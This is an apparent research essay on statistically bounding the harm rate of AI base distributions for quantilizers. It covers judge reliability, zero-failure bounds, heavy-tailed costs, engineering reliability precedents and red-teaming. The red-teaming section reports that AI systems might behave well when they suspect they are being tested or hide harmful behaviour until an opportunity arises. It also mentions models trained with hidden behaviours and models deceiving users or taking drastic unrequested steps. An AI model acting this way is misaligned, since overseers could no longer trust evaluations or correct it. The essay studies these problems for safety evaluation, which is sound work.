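Several recent papers checked model judges against people. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 replies that a judge had already marked. In *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a method for making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, people checked 500 replies. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), Zhang, Wang and Lei read conversations between customers and a food and drink ordering agent, and compared their findings with those of the product's built-in quality check.

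| Source | Harm or defects missed | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | about 13% | about 13% |
| *SARSteer* | 1.6% (3 of 186) | 13.7% (43 of 314) |
| Zhang and colleagues, first batch | 78% (7 of 9 recurring problems) | not measured |
| Zhang and colleagues, second batch | 100% (23 of 23 defects) | not measured |

The first two papers report lower figures for misses, 9.6% and 3 in 500, because they divide by all the samples. The formula needs the misses as a share of the harmful samples.

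The *SARSteer* judge would be useful for measuring common harm. If it flagged 20% of a model's replies, the corrected harm rate would be about 7%. It would be useless if only one reply in a million were harmful, because only about one flag in 140,000 would be correct if its false-alarm rate stayed the same. That rate might well be lower on ordinary output, since all 43 false alarms were refusals that went on to discuss the topic harmlessly. The 26 harms that the other judge missed were subtle.

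In the evaluation of the food-ordering agent, the judge noted problems that had no effect on the final result. It scored each of 220 conversations for intent, brand voice and personalization, and could add a note about suspected bugs. It wrote 125 notes, of which 114 described errors in the shopping cart or order confirmation. It filed 113 of those 114 under "brand voice" because it had no suitable category. The final pass-or-fail check didn't use the scores and passed all 220 conversations. The judge also used "brand voice" for problems in conversations where a customer mentions a dairy allergy and then asks the agent to confirm an order containing dairy.

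When the check flags nothing, r is zero and the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a harm rate of zero or less, however many defects there are. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a check that flags nothing puts no limit on the true rate without independent human data. The study covered one company's product, most of the defects were service failures, and the test conversations deliberately included many hard cases, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

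People also miss defects. Two annotators separately read 80 of these conversations and found defects in 15 and 9 of them, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect. Comparing two annotators gives some idea of how much each one misses, but it can't reveal a harm that neither would recognize.

A judge may also do worse on the output of a new model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four well-known safety judges against 6,642 human labels for replies from four models under five kinds of attack. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic. People labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged, so easy cases were mostly missing and the judges would probably do better in ordinary use. Still, reusing a judge's calibration on a different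 base distribution is valid only if the judge behaves the same on both, and these results suggest it may not.

LLM judges may be especially unreliable for checking a firm's trading agent. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) measured how consistent judges are with themselves and with each other, without correct answers to compare against. The judges were generally poor at identifying safety problems in advice on regulated subjects such as finance, and better at spotting explicit violence.

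### From a harm rate to an expected cost

Even a perfect judge of harm would only measure how often replies are harmful, not how severe the harm is. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if the model showed an intent to comply, even when its instructions would have failed in practice. This definition may suit tests of refusals, but it treats useless malicious code and a working weapon design alike.

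An event with a probability of one in a billion and a cost of a trillion units adds 1,000 to the expected cost. Adding such an event to the trading table raises the traders' expected cost from 2 to about 1,002, and the bound for the 0.1-quantilizer from 20 to about 10,020. The harm rate hardly changes, and a sample of a million trades has only about a one in a thousand chance of including the event.

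*The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) proved that no method can pin down the mean of an arbitrary unbounded quantity from samples. The theorem applies to any collection of distributions with finite means, provided that every possible value of the mean occurs in the collection and that mixtures of its distributions also belong to it. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) shows that if a method gives a range that contains the true mean at least 95% of the time for every distribution in the collection, the range must also contain any other number at least 95% of the time. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that a method that makes no assumptions about the distribution can't give an interval of finite length.

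Those statements allow values that are unbounded in both directions, but knowing that cost can't be negative doesn't help. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a short construction for non-negative quantities in which an event with probability τ (tau) and value v/τ adds v to the mean, however small τ is.

Suppose an evaluator draws a million actions from the base distribution and every one has zero cost. The base might be harmless, or it might be identical except for one action with a probability of one in 100 million and a cost of 100 billion, which gives it an expected cost of 1,000. A million draws from the second base miss that action 99% of the time. A method whose upper limit on expected cost is right 95% of the time for every base must therefore report at least 1,000 for nearly every zero-cost sample.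 Raising the rare action's cost raises the required limit without end, so the only valid limit is infinity.

The theorem doesn't apply to harm rates, because they can't exceed 1. It also doesn't rule out lower limits on expected cost, and Budde and colleagues give a method that converges on the true mean from below. But a designer needs an upper limit to call a base distribution safe.

### Caps on cost

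The simplest approach is to assume that no action can cost more than some maximum M. If a perfect judge finds no harm in a million samples, the harm rate is at most about 3 in a million, and the expected cost is at most about 0.000003 × M. That bound is 0.003 units if M is 1,000, the cost of the crash in the trading table, and 3 million units if M is a trillion.

Budde and colleagues recommend a method that also works when the samples' costs vary. It replaces a small share of the lowest sample costs with the maximum possible cost, then takes the average. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a sample's distribution can stray from the true one, sets the size of that share at about 0.14% for a million samples at 95% confidence. The resulting interval is never wider than the one from Hoeffding's inequality, the better-known tool for bounded quantities, and can be half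 as wide. But when every sample is clean, the method gives a much looser bound than the simple calculation, 1.4 units compared with 0.003.

The cap has to come from somewhere other than the sample. Budde and colleagues analyse computer models of systems, and can often find the largest possible reward in the model's description. A trading firm can similarly cap its own losses by limiting the money in the agent's account, but it can't cap everyone else's losses in a crash this way.

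For the largest disasters, extinction might set the upper limit on the loss. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, discusses this as a problem for US government agencies that use cost-benefit analysis. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in his "dismal theorem" that, under certain assumptions, extreme climate outcomes can be likely enough to make the expected loss infinite. Phillips-Robins replies that extinction isn't infinitely bad, since people accept some risk of death in exchange for other things, but concedes that the answer then depends heavily on where the limit is set.

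The legal scholar Richard Posner has estimated that extinction would cost at least $600 trillion. With that figure as the cap on cost, an evaluator would need about 1.8 quadrillion clean samples to show, from those samples alone, that a base's expected cost is below $1 per decision. A cap ten times higher would require ten times as many.

A very high cap also lets far-fetched disasters dominate the calculation. Posner's example is the fear that a particle accelerator might create an exotic form of matter and destroy the Earth. If extinction is bad enough, even a slight suggestion of this could rule out building any accelerators, and an equally speculative story about a stock trade could rule out any base distribution. Phillips-Robins argues that claims of more extreme stakes deserve lower probabilities, and that a calculation resting on tiny probabilities of huge losses also needs a convincing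 explanation in words. For a base distribution, this means asking how an ordinary trade could lead to the disaster. The answer may justify a probability far lower than sampling can establish, but the confidence then comes from understanding how trades work.

### Assumptions about the tail

*Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) lists the usual conditions for estimating an unknown mean: a known maximum, a known limit on the variance, or some other condition strong enough to control the upper tail. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) uses a variance limit and stresses that it must be known in advance. Without one, there is no useful test even of whether the mean is zero.

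An event with a cost of a trillion and a probability of one in a billion gives the cost under the base distribution a standard deviation of about 32 million. An evaluator who assumes that the standard deviation is at most 1,000 will get a tight upper bound on the expected cost from a million samples, but only because the assumption already excludes the event.

Guessing the tail from the rest of the data is risky, as Phillips-Robins illustrates with share prices. From 1871 to 2021, the largest monthly fall in the S&P 500 was 26.4% and the largest rise was 50.3%. If monthly changes had followed a bell curve with the same mean and spread, the largest fall would have been about 15% and the largest rise about 16%.

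### Constraining the whole cost distribution

A designer could also stop relying on the average cost. Safe RLHF trains a language model to be helpful while keeping its average cost below a limit, as estimated by a second model trained on people's judgements of harm. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* that the average gives too little information about rare disasters. They want the trained model to be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of cost, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. In their tests, a model trained this way gave less harmful answers than one trained with Safe RLHF, including on harmful requests from outside its training data, and was about as helpful.

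The method optimizes a weaker requirement than the condition itself. It estimates the two cost distributions from samples, adds up the gaps at the points where the trained model has the lower cost, and requires the total to be large enough. A model could meet this requirement by greatly reducing common, mild harms while becoming slightly more likely to do something terrible. The costs also come from a learned model, which has the blind spots of any learned cost function.

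A quantilizer already satisfies a version of the condition, because its bound on harm rates applies at every level t if we count every action that costs more than t as harmful. If a judge can tell how bad an action is, an evaluator can estimate the base's probability of exceeding each level without assuming anything about the tail. But with a million samples, the upper confidence limit on that probability can't go below about 3 in a million at any level, so after quantilizing at q = 0.01, the chance of a disaster can't be bounded below about 3 in 10,000.

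## What clean samples can show

The simplest test of a base distribution is to draw actions from it and ask a judge whether any are harmful. If the judge is perfect and finds no harmful actions, the highest harm rate that is still plausible depends only on how many actions the judge examined.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the base harm rate. One draw is harmless with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The evaluator looks for the value of p at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

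(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the zero-failure bound, which medical statisticians call the rule of three. For 10,000 clean draws, it gives an upper bound of 0.03%. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

If the true harm rate were above 0.03%, a test of 10,000 draws would come out clean less than 5% of the time. That is what 95% confidence means here, and it isn't the probability that the base distribution is safe.

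If the judge finds k harmful actions, the evaluator looks for the p at which a sample would contain k or fewer of them 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, i)·p^i·(1 − p)^(n−i) = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i draws out of n. The solution is the Clopper–Pearson upper limit, proposed in 1934. When k = 0, it reduces to the zero-failure bound.

| Harmful actions found | 95% upper limit on the harm rate | With 10,000 draws |
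|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.030% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.047% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.063% |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 0.105% |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 0.170% |

The full Clopper–Pearson interval also has a lower limit, the p at which k or more harms would have a 2.5% chance of occurring, and it allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. One harm in 10,000 draws gives an interval from 0.00025% to 0.056%. The method makes no approximation, so the interval misses the true rate at most 5% of the time, for any n and any true rate.

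A test that allows no harmful samples fails many acceptable bases. If the highest tolerable rate of harm is p₀ and the evaluator draws 3/p₀ samples, a base with half that rate passes only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it passes 74% of the time. If the evaluator instead draws 4.7/p₀ samples and allows one harmful sample, the base with a tenth of the tolerable rate passes 92% of the time.

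The evaluator has to choose the allowance and the sample size before seeing any results. A clean sample is also weaker evidence when it is the best of several. If developers test 20 candidate bases that all have a harm rate of 0.03%, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them produces no harms in 10,000 draws, and the developers will want to use that one.

### Independent draws from a fixed distribution

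The calculation multiplies n identical factors, so the draws must be independent and come from the same distribution. A language model with fixed weights, a fixed prompt and fresh randomness for each reply satisfies both conditions, but trading records don't. Suppose 10,000 recorded trades come from 100 days, and the state of the market determines whether all of a day's trades do harm or none do. The record then contains only 100 independent observations, and the bound is about 3% instead of 0.03%.

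*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) studies this problem for software in nuclear plants and self-driving cars. A sudden change in driving conditions can cause a car to make several mistakes in a row, and a failure that corrupts a program's internal state can make the next failure more likely. In the paper's model, the chance of failure on each run depends on whether the previous run failed.

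A program that fails in 1% of its runs, but only in rare and very long bursts, can pass thousands of tests in a row. Salako and Zhao found that a clean record sometimes justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures, because isolated failures are evidence that failures don't come in bursts. They also found that testing is futile if an assessor starts with too little confidence in the system. A long enough clean run then lowers that confidence, because the longer the run, the better bursts explain it compared with a merely low failure rate.

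The distribution must also stay fixed. For vehicles, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as support for a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software. For a base distribution, if the judge finds a harmful action and the developers retrain the model to remove it, the count of clean draws goes back to zero.

The bound also assumes a reliable judge, and one that catches only a share s of the harms weakens it to 3/(sn).

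### Ten thousand clean samples

Suppose a trading firm draws 10,000 actions from its base distribution and a perfect judge finds none harmful. The firm can then be 95% confident that the base harm rate is at most 0.03%. But it plans to use a quantile of 0.001, which can make harm 1,000 times as common among the selected actions. Up to 30% of them could therefore be harmful.

The evaluator could instead rank the 10,000 actions by proxy utility and show the judge only the top ten. These are the top 0.1% of the sample, so they are roughly the actions the quantilizer would choose from. If all ten are harmless, solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit of 26% on the harm rate among selected actions. The tenth-best score in the sample only roughly marks the top 0.1% of the distribution, but this changes the limit very little.

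They agree because the 30% figure assumes the worst case, in which all of the base's harm is in the top slice. Only about ten of the 10,000 draws come from that slice, so the other 9,990 give almost no information about this quantilizer's behavior. To bring the limit on its harm rate down to 1%, the judge would have to find no harm in 300,000 draws from the base, or in 300 of the quantilizer's choices.

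### Testing the base or testing the outputs

A designer who will tolerate a harm rate of ε among selected actions can test either the base or the quantilizer's output. In a base test, the judge examines draws from the base until the zero-failure bound is below qε, the highest base harm rate that the guarantee allows. This takes 3/(qε) draws. In an output test, the judge examines the quantilizer's choices until the bound is below ε, which takes 3/ε choices. The simplest quantilizer makes 1/q draws from the base for each choice, so the output test also uses 3/(qε) draws.

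| | Base test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Draws from the base | 3/(qε) | 3/(qε) |
| Actions the judge examines | 3/(qε) | 3/ε |
| The same, for q = 0.01 and ε = one in a million | 300 million | 3 million |
| What a clean result covers | Every proxy utility | The proxy utility in the test |

The output test takes much less work whenever judging an action takes more work than sampling one. If judging takes one minute per action, 300 million actions would take 2,500 people a year of full-time work, while 3 million would take 25 people.

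The base test covers more because the quantilizer's guarantee holds for any ranking of the actions. Developers can replace the proxy utility after the test, or even use the test results to design it, and the bound still applies. An output test doesn't cover a new proxy utility, which may give high scores to actions that the old one ranked too low to be selected. If q = 0.01, a base test takes as much judging as 100 output tests, so it saves work only for a firm that expects to use the same base with more than 100 proxy utilities.

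An output test at one quantile also limits the harm rate at a smaller quantile, but less tightly. Moving from q = 0.01 to q = 0.001 makes each action at most ten times as likely, so the limit rises from ε to 10ε. The test gives almost no protection at a larger quantile, because the quantilizer would then choose actions that ranked too low for it to include.

Neither plan covers contexts that the evaluator didn't test. If the evaluator samples from many prompts, both limits apply to the average harm rate across them, and one prompt may be far more dangerous than the average.

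### Kinds of harm not yet seen

Sorting harmful actions by kind, instead of only counting them, gives the evaluator some information about kinds of harm that haven't appeared yet. Suppose the judge finds 40 harmful actions in 10,000 draws: 22 fake orders, 11 trades on leaked information, 4 hidden losses, and one each of a false rumour, a forged signature and a bribe.

The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next draw shows a new kind of harm by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of draws. Here the estimate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%.

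This works because we can set aside each of the 10,000 draws in turn and check whether its kind appears among the rest. If we count harmless actions as one kind, only the forged signature, the rumour and the bribe have no match. The next draw should therefore be of a kind not yet seen about 3 times in 10,000. On average, this estimate is too high by at most 1/n.

The estimate is useful if designers can filter out the kinds of harm they have found. If the filters catch every case of those kinds, the base harm rate falls from about 0.4% to about 0.03%, which is the probability of the unseen kinds. Quantilizing at q = 0.001 can multiply this remaining rate by up to 1,000, so up to about 30% of the selected actions could be harmful in a way nobody has seen before.

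The estimate itself is uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that, with probability 1 − δ, the error is at most

1/n + 2.42·√(ln(4/δ)/n).

With 10,000 draws and 95% confidence, this guarantee allows an error of 5 percentage points, more than 100 times the estimate. The allowance is so large because the guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution, including those where most of the probability lies in kinds that haven't appeared yet. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error between 0.608/n and 0.618/n, which means a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points for 10,000 draws. The error is usually much smaller for rare harms, but a sample with three harms that each appeared once could easily have had one or six.

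An evaluator who wants a firm limit can draw a second batch. If 10,000 fresh draws contain no kind of harm that was missing from the first batch, the zero-failure bound limits the total probability of all such kinds to at most 0.03%.

Software testers use the Good–Turing estimate in another way. *STADS* (2018) treats testing with randomly generated inputs as a search for new species, where each new program behaviour is a discovery. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that when no test has exposed an error, the first one would be a new behaviour, so the estimated chance that the next input triggers any new behaviour is an upper bound on the chance that it exposes an error.

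Suppose 10,000 harmless trades from the trading firm fall into 400 kinds, 150 of which appear only once. The estimated chance of a new kind is 1.5%, so the estimated chance of a harmful trade is no higher. This limit is 50 times as high as the zero-failure bound, but the judge has to examine only 400 trades, one of each kind, provided that no kind mixes harmful and harmless trades. The method fails for long written replies unless someone groups them sensibly, because if every reply counts as its own kind, every kind appears once and the estimate is 100%.

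The usual guarantees for the Good–Turing estimate assume a sample size fixed in advance, but evaluators often keep testing until the results satisfy them. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a bound on the total probability of unseen kinds of failure that remains valid no matter when the evaluator stops.

### What engineers learned about very low failure rates

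Engineers faced this problem long before anyone proposed quantilizers. Aircraft regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once every 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at the same time would take 114 years.

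Butler and Finelli also looked at whether fixing bugs as they are found would help. In one experiment, removing bugs cut a program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six recorded stages. They fitted a trend line to these results and extended it to the required level of about 3 in a quadrillion per input. By that trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

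Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why debugging improves reliability more and more slowly. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the remaining ones cause failures less often and removing each of them helps less. In their data from a command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A study of some large systems found that about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini add that a bad repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the program.

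Developers who retrain a base each time they find a harmful output are in much the same position, because the common harms disappear first.

The safety target for self-driving cars is close to the rate of one in 100 million that a quantilizer might need. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), calculates how far a fleet of 100 cars would have to drive to show that it was as safe as human drivers, assuming the cars drove day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

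| Claim, at 95% confidence | Miles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, with no deaths in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The death rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| A death rate 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance that the test detects it | 11 billion | 500 years |

The 275 million miles again come from the zero-failure bound, 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The second and third claims need many more miles because the evaluator must observe dozens of deaths or more. Crashes of any severity are much more common, so if the fleet had none, it could show in about a month that its crash rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety through test driving alone before they sell the cars.

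The comparison is too pessimistic in one way, because a car has to drive every mile in real time, while a computer can draw many actions from a base at once, far faster than any agent would use them. Butler and Finelli recognize this exception. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure at their required level falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. But they note that someone must also check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program. For a base distribution, the judge does this checking. The output test is often the only practical plan because it needs only 1/100 as much judging at q = 0.01.

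### Starting with some confidence

The zero-failure bound does not use anything the evaluator knew before the test. A Bayesian evaluator starts with a probability for each possible harm rate and updates them as results arrive. Littlewood and Strigini applied this approach to a program that has run for some time without failing. If the evaluator starts with no opinion about its failure rate, the program has only a 50% chance of running for the same length of time again without failing.

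By the same reasoning, 10,000 clean draws give even odds that the next 10,000 will also be clean. A simple quantilizer with q = 0.001 makes 1,000 draws per decision, so those next 10,000 draws would cover ten decisions.

Littlewood and Strigini show how strong an evaluator's earlier beliefs must be to change the result. In their example, an evaluator tests a program for 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that it has an even chance of running for a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the evaluator must have put the chance at about 46% before the test.

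Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out how much testing such beliefs can save. Few assessors can justify a probability for every possible failure rate, so the method asks for one statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is at most g". It then uses the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement. For a clean test, this puts the 90% exactly at g and the other 10% just above b, the rate the assessor hopes to rule out. If θ (theta) is the starting confidence, the odds that the system is good enough after n clean trials are

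θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(b − g)).

To reach 95% confidence, these odds have to be 19 to 1. Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the RAND target, with g set at a hundredth of the human death rate. An assessor who starts 90% confident that the rate is no higher than g needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with RAND's 275 million, while one who starts 10% confident needs 476 million. If this starting confidence is all the assessor can justify, no amount of driving will support a claim that the rate is below g. An assessor who treats every possible death rate as equally likely at the start needs almost exactly the RAND figure.

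The same formula applies to a base distribution. Suppose a designer must show that the base harm rate is at most one in 100 million, and is already 90% confident that it is at most one in 10 billion. About 75 million clean draws are enough, a quarter of what the zero-failure bound requires. But 10,000 clean draws would raise the designer's confidence only from 90% to 90.0009%, so nearly all of that confidence would come from whatever justified the 90%.

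Zhao and colleagues suggest that, for cars, the starting confidence could come from simulation or from simple backup systems that engineers can check by conventional methods. A quantilizer's designers could put a simple filter between the base distribution and the selection step, but they would still have to justify their confidence that it catches the harms that matter.

A good record with earlier systems is weaker evidence than it seems. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an evaluator with no other information should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding next time. Nine successes give about 91%, close to the starting confidence in the example. Success here means that each of the nine earlier bases had a true harm rate below one in 10 billion, which the developers couldn't have learned from ordinary testing.

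Updates to the base also reduce confidence in it. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that receives new software after completing its 69 million miles. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the car needs about 19 million more miles without a death. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed, because an 80% belief that the update did no damage is weaker than the 90% belief that supported the original claim.

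## What red-teaming and adversarial search can show

Random sampling is unlikely to find rare harms, so evaluators also use red-teaming, a deliberate search for harmful behaviour by people or programs. They choose the situations, study the responses and follow up on whatever looks promising. In an afternoon, they may find a failure that would take millions of random draws to appear.

A single harmful action proves that the base distribution can produce harm, even if all later tests are clean. A search that finds nothing shows much less. The zero-failure bound assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, but each of a red team's attempts depends on the results of earlier ones. Red-teamers also pick contexts that seem likely to cause trouble, while an estimate needs contexts to appear as often as they would in use.

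Suppose a firm hires former regulators to test its trading model. They invent 500 market mornings on which a trader might be tempted to cause a crash, and the model behaves well on all of them. The zero-failure bound for 500 random draws is 0.6%, but it doesn't apply because these mornings weren't drawn at random. If the model places fake orders on one in ten quiet mornings, and nearly all mornings are quiet, the true harm rate is close to 10%.

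In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, lists other ways a search can miss harmful behavior. Users may try inputs that the red team never considered, or search with more resources than the red team had. A capable AI system might also deliberately behave well when it suspects it is being tested.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that current safety evaluations look for inputs that lead to harm but disregard the randomness of the model's output. If a red team tries a prompt once and gets a harmless reply, the arithmetic behind the zero-failure bound rules out only harm rates above 95% for that prompt.

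Many language models sample without cutting off unlikely words, so they give some probability to every possible text, including harmful ones. For these models, γ(H) is above zero before anyone searches, and the designer needs to know how large it is.

### Ten harmful replies

A language model writes text in short pieces called tokens, and an evaluator can compute the probability of a reply by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a search finds ten distinct harmful replies to one morning's prompt, and their probabilities under the base sum to one in ten million. A single draw can produce only one of the ten, so this sum is the probability of drawing any of them, and the base harm rate for that prompt is at least one in ten million.

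This lower bound needs no confidence level because it isn't estimated from samples, and it can be enough to reject a base. At q = 0.01 and a tolerance of one in a million, the base's probability of a dangerous action can be at most one in 100 million, and this base's is at least ten times that. If all ten replies rank in the top 1% by proxy utility, the quantilizer will choose one of them about once in 100,000 decisions.

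The search gives no upper bound on the harm rate, because the base might also give a probability of one in 100 to an eleventh harmful reply that the searchers never tried. An upper bound requires another method, such as random sampling. If the firm drew 10 million replies and a perfect judge found no harm in them, the zero-failure bound would be 3 in 10 million. The search and the sample together would then place the harm rate between 1 and 3 in 10 million.

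Lower bounds of this kind are usually loose. A reply of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion, although the model may write something equivalent far more often. If there are a million equally likely ways to word the same manipulation, each accounts for a millionth of the manipulation's total probability. The bounds are even looser for models that reason before they answer, because the probability of an answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it.

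Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has a method for putting a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses fit a description in ordinary language, rather than on the probability of an exact text. Its description on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page calls this the propensity bound. According to the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, the bound comes from sampling a separate proposal model.

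Most red teams vary the prompt as well, so the evaluator also needs to know how likely each prompt is to come up in use. A prompt that produces harm half the time adds 5 in a billion to the overall harm rate if one request in 100 million looks like it, and 5 in 1,000 if one request in 100 does. The evaluator has to estimate this frequency from records of what people ask, because it can't be computed from the model.

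### Turning a search into a sample

ARC suggests viewing a red team as a process that produces inputs, rather than as a search for particular ones. We can then ask how likely it is to produce an input that causes a catastrophe. That probability may be small but positive even if the team usually finds nothing.

Red-teaming can put an upper limit on the harm rate only if attempts follow a known, fixed rule. A program that writes each test prompt by the same random procedure meets this condition, but a team that changes its approach after every reply meets it only if we treat the whole campaign as a single attempt. Let D be the distribution of contexts the rule produces. After 10,000 independent, harmless attempts, the harm rate under D is at most 0.03% at 95% confidence. If no context is more than B times as common in use as it is under D, the harm rate in use is at most B times the rate under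 D, by the same argument that proves the quantilizer's bound. With B = 100, the limit is 3%. If some context occurs in use but never under D, no such B exists, and the test results don't limit the harm rate in use.

ARC raises the same difficulty for an AI system that is only pretending to be harmless. The system may know that it will one day meet a particular input that gives it a good opportunity to do damage. If the red team can't produce that input, even a perfect estimate under D will miss the danger.

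### How much of the harm did the search find?

An evaluator could get an upper bound from a list of known failures by showing that the list covers most of the harmful set. One way to estimate coverage is to compare the lists of two teams. Suppose one team finds 20 kinds of harm, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of what the first team found, so we might guess that it found half of all the kinds, which would make the total 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five would remain unfound.

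The guess at the number of kinds is too low if some kinds are easy for everyone to find and others are hard. Even a correct count would not show how much of the probability of harm the list covers, because the five missing kinds could have any probability. Measuring that share takes random draws from the base. If ordinary sampling turns up 20 harmful replies and 15 are of kinds already on the list, the list covers about 75% of the base's probability of harm, and at least 54% at 95% confidence. But an evaluator who can collect 20 harmful replies this way already has a good estimate of the harm rate without the search.

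Researchers can also plant harms in a model and see how many an auditor finds. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of 56 language models that researchers trained to have hidden behaviours. An AI agent's success at investigating these models varied greatly with the training method, and behaviours trained with synthetic documents were easier to find than those trained with demonstrations. The detection rate for planted harms may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate for harms that arise by accident.

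Weak searchers can also make a model look safe. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), existing AI auditors either refuse to play a malicious user or fail to get the model to do harmful work, so their estimates of catastrophic risk are too low.

### Learning from weaker agents

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato et al., 2018) was an early attempt to combine search with estimation. It tested a simulated driver and a simulated humanoid. The finished agents failed so rarely that they provided almost no failures to learn from, but weaker versions from earlier in training failed often. Uesato and colleagues used those earlier failures to train a model that predicts, from an episode's starting conditions, whether the agent will fail. They then tested the finished agents on starting conditions that the model rated as risky.

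| Agent | Median episodes to a failure, random starts | Implied failure rate | Median episodes to a failure, chosen starts | Implied failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 1,000 | 0.07% | 5 | 13% |
| Human-like body | 110,000 | 0.0006% | 33 | 2% |

The implied rates assume that episodes are independent and equally likely to fail. The 13% and 2% measure how well the predictor found failures. Treating the 2% as the human-like agent's ordinary failure rate would overstate that rate more than 3,000-fold. Uesato and colleagues could still estimate the ordinary rate without bias, because they knew how much more often they had tested each start than it would ordinarily occur and could correct for this with importance weights.

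The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in the same situations. It can find a failure if this is true in a single case, but it can estimate the failure rate only if this is true of every kind of failure that contributes much to the rate. For example, a weak driving agent that never reaches high speed provides no examples of what goes wrong at high speed. When the base is a language model, the method may miss harm that only the finished model is competent enough to do.

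*Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (2019) reports a similar search over maze layouts. Agents that performed as well as people on average sometimes failed to find the goal in surprisingly simple mazes.

Later researchers applied these ideas to language models. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) uses the highest probabilities of bad behaviour found in a modest set of tests to forecast failures at up to 1,000 times as many queries. Pernice and Aranguri start from a variant of the model with less safety training, much as Uesato and colleagues started from weaker agents, and report needing 30 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

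### What developers report

Much red-teaming is now automated. In Petri, an open-source tool from the AI developer Anthropic, an "auditor" model takes a short scenario description, called a seed, and acts it out with the model under test. A judge model then scores the transcript for traits such as deceiving the user. In the first release (Anthropic, *Petri*, 2025), five auditors each ran 111 seeds on each of 14 models, giving 555 transcripts per model. Five judges scored every transcript.

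Anthropic warns that the overall scores in its *Petri 2.0* (2026), which uses 181 seeds and 362 transcripts per model, are "rarely useful in absolute terms". The scores depend on how many seeds could bring out the behaviour, a number Anthropic calls "largely arbitrary". Suppose 20 of the 181 seeds give a model a chance to deceive someone, and it does so in half of them. The deception rate is 5.5%. Adding 20 more such seeds would raise it to 10% without any change in the model.

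Results also depend on the details of a scenario. Anthropic made its scenarios more realistic, because models that recognize a test may behave better than they would in use. Several models then took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave had become less obvious and some models had missed them.

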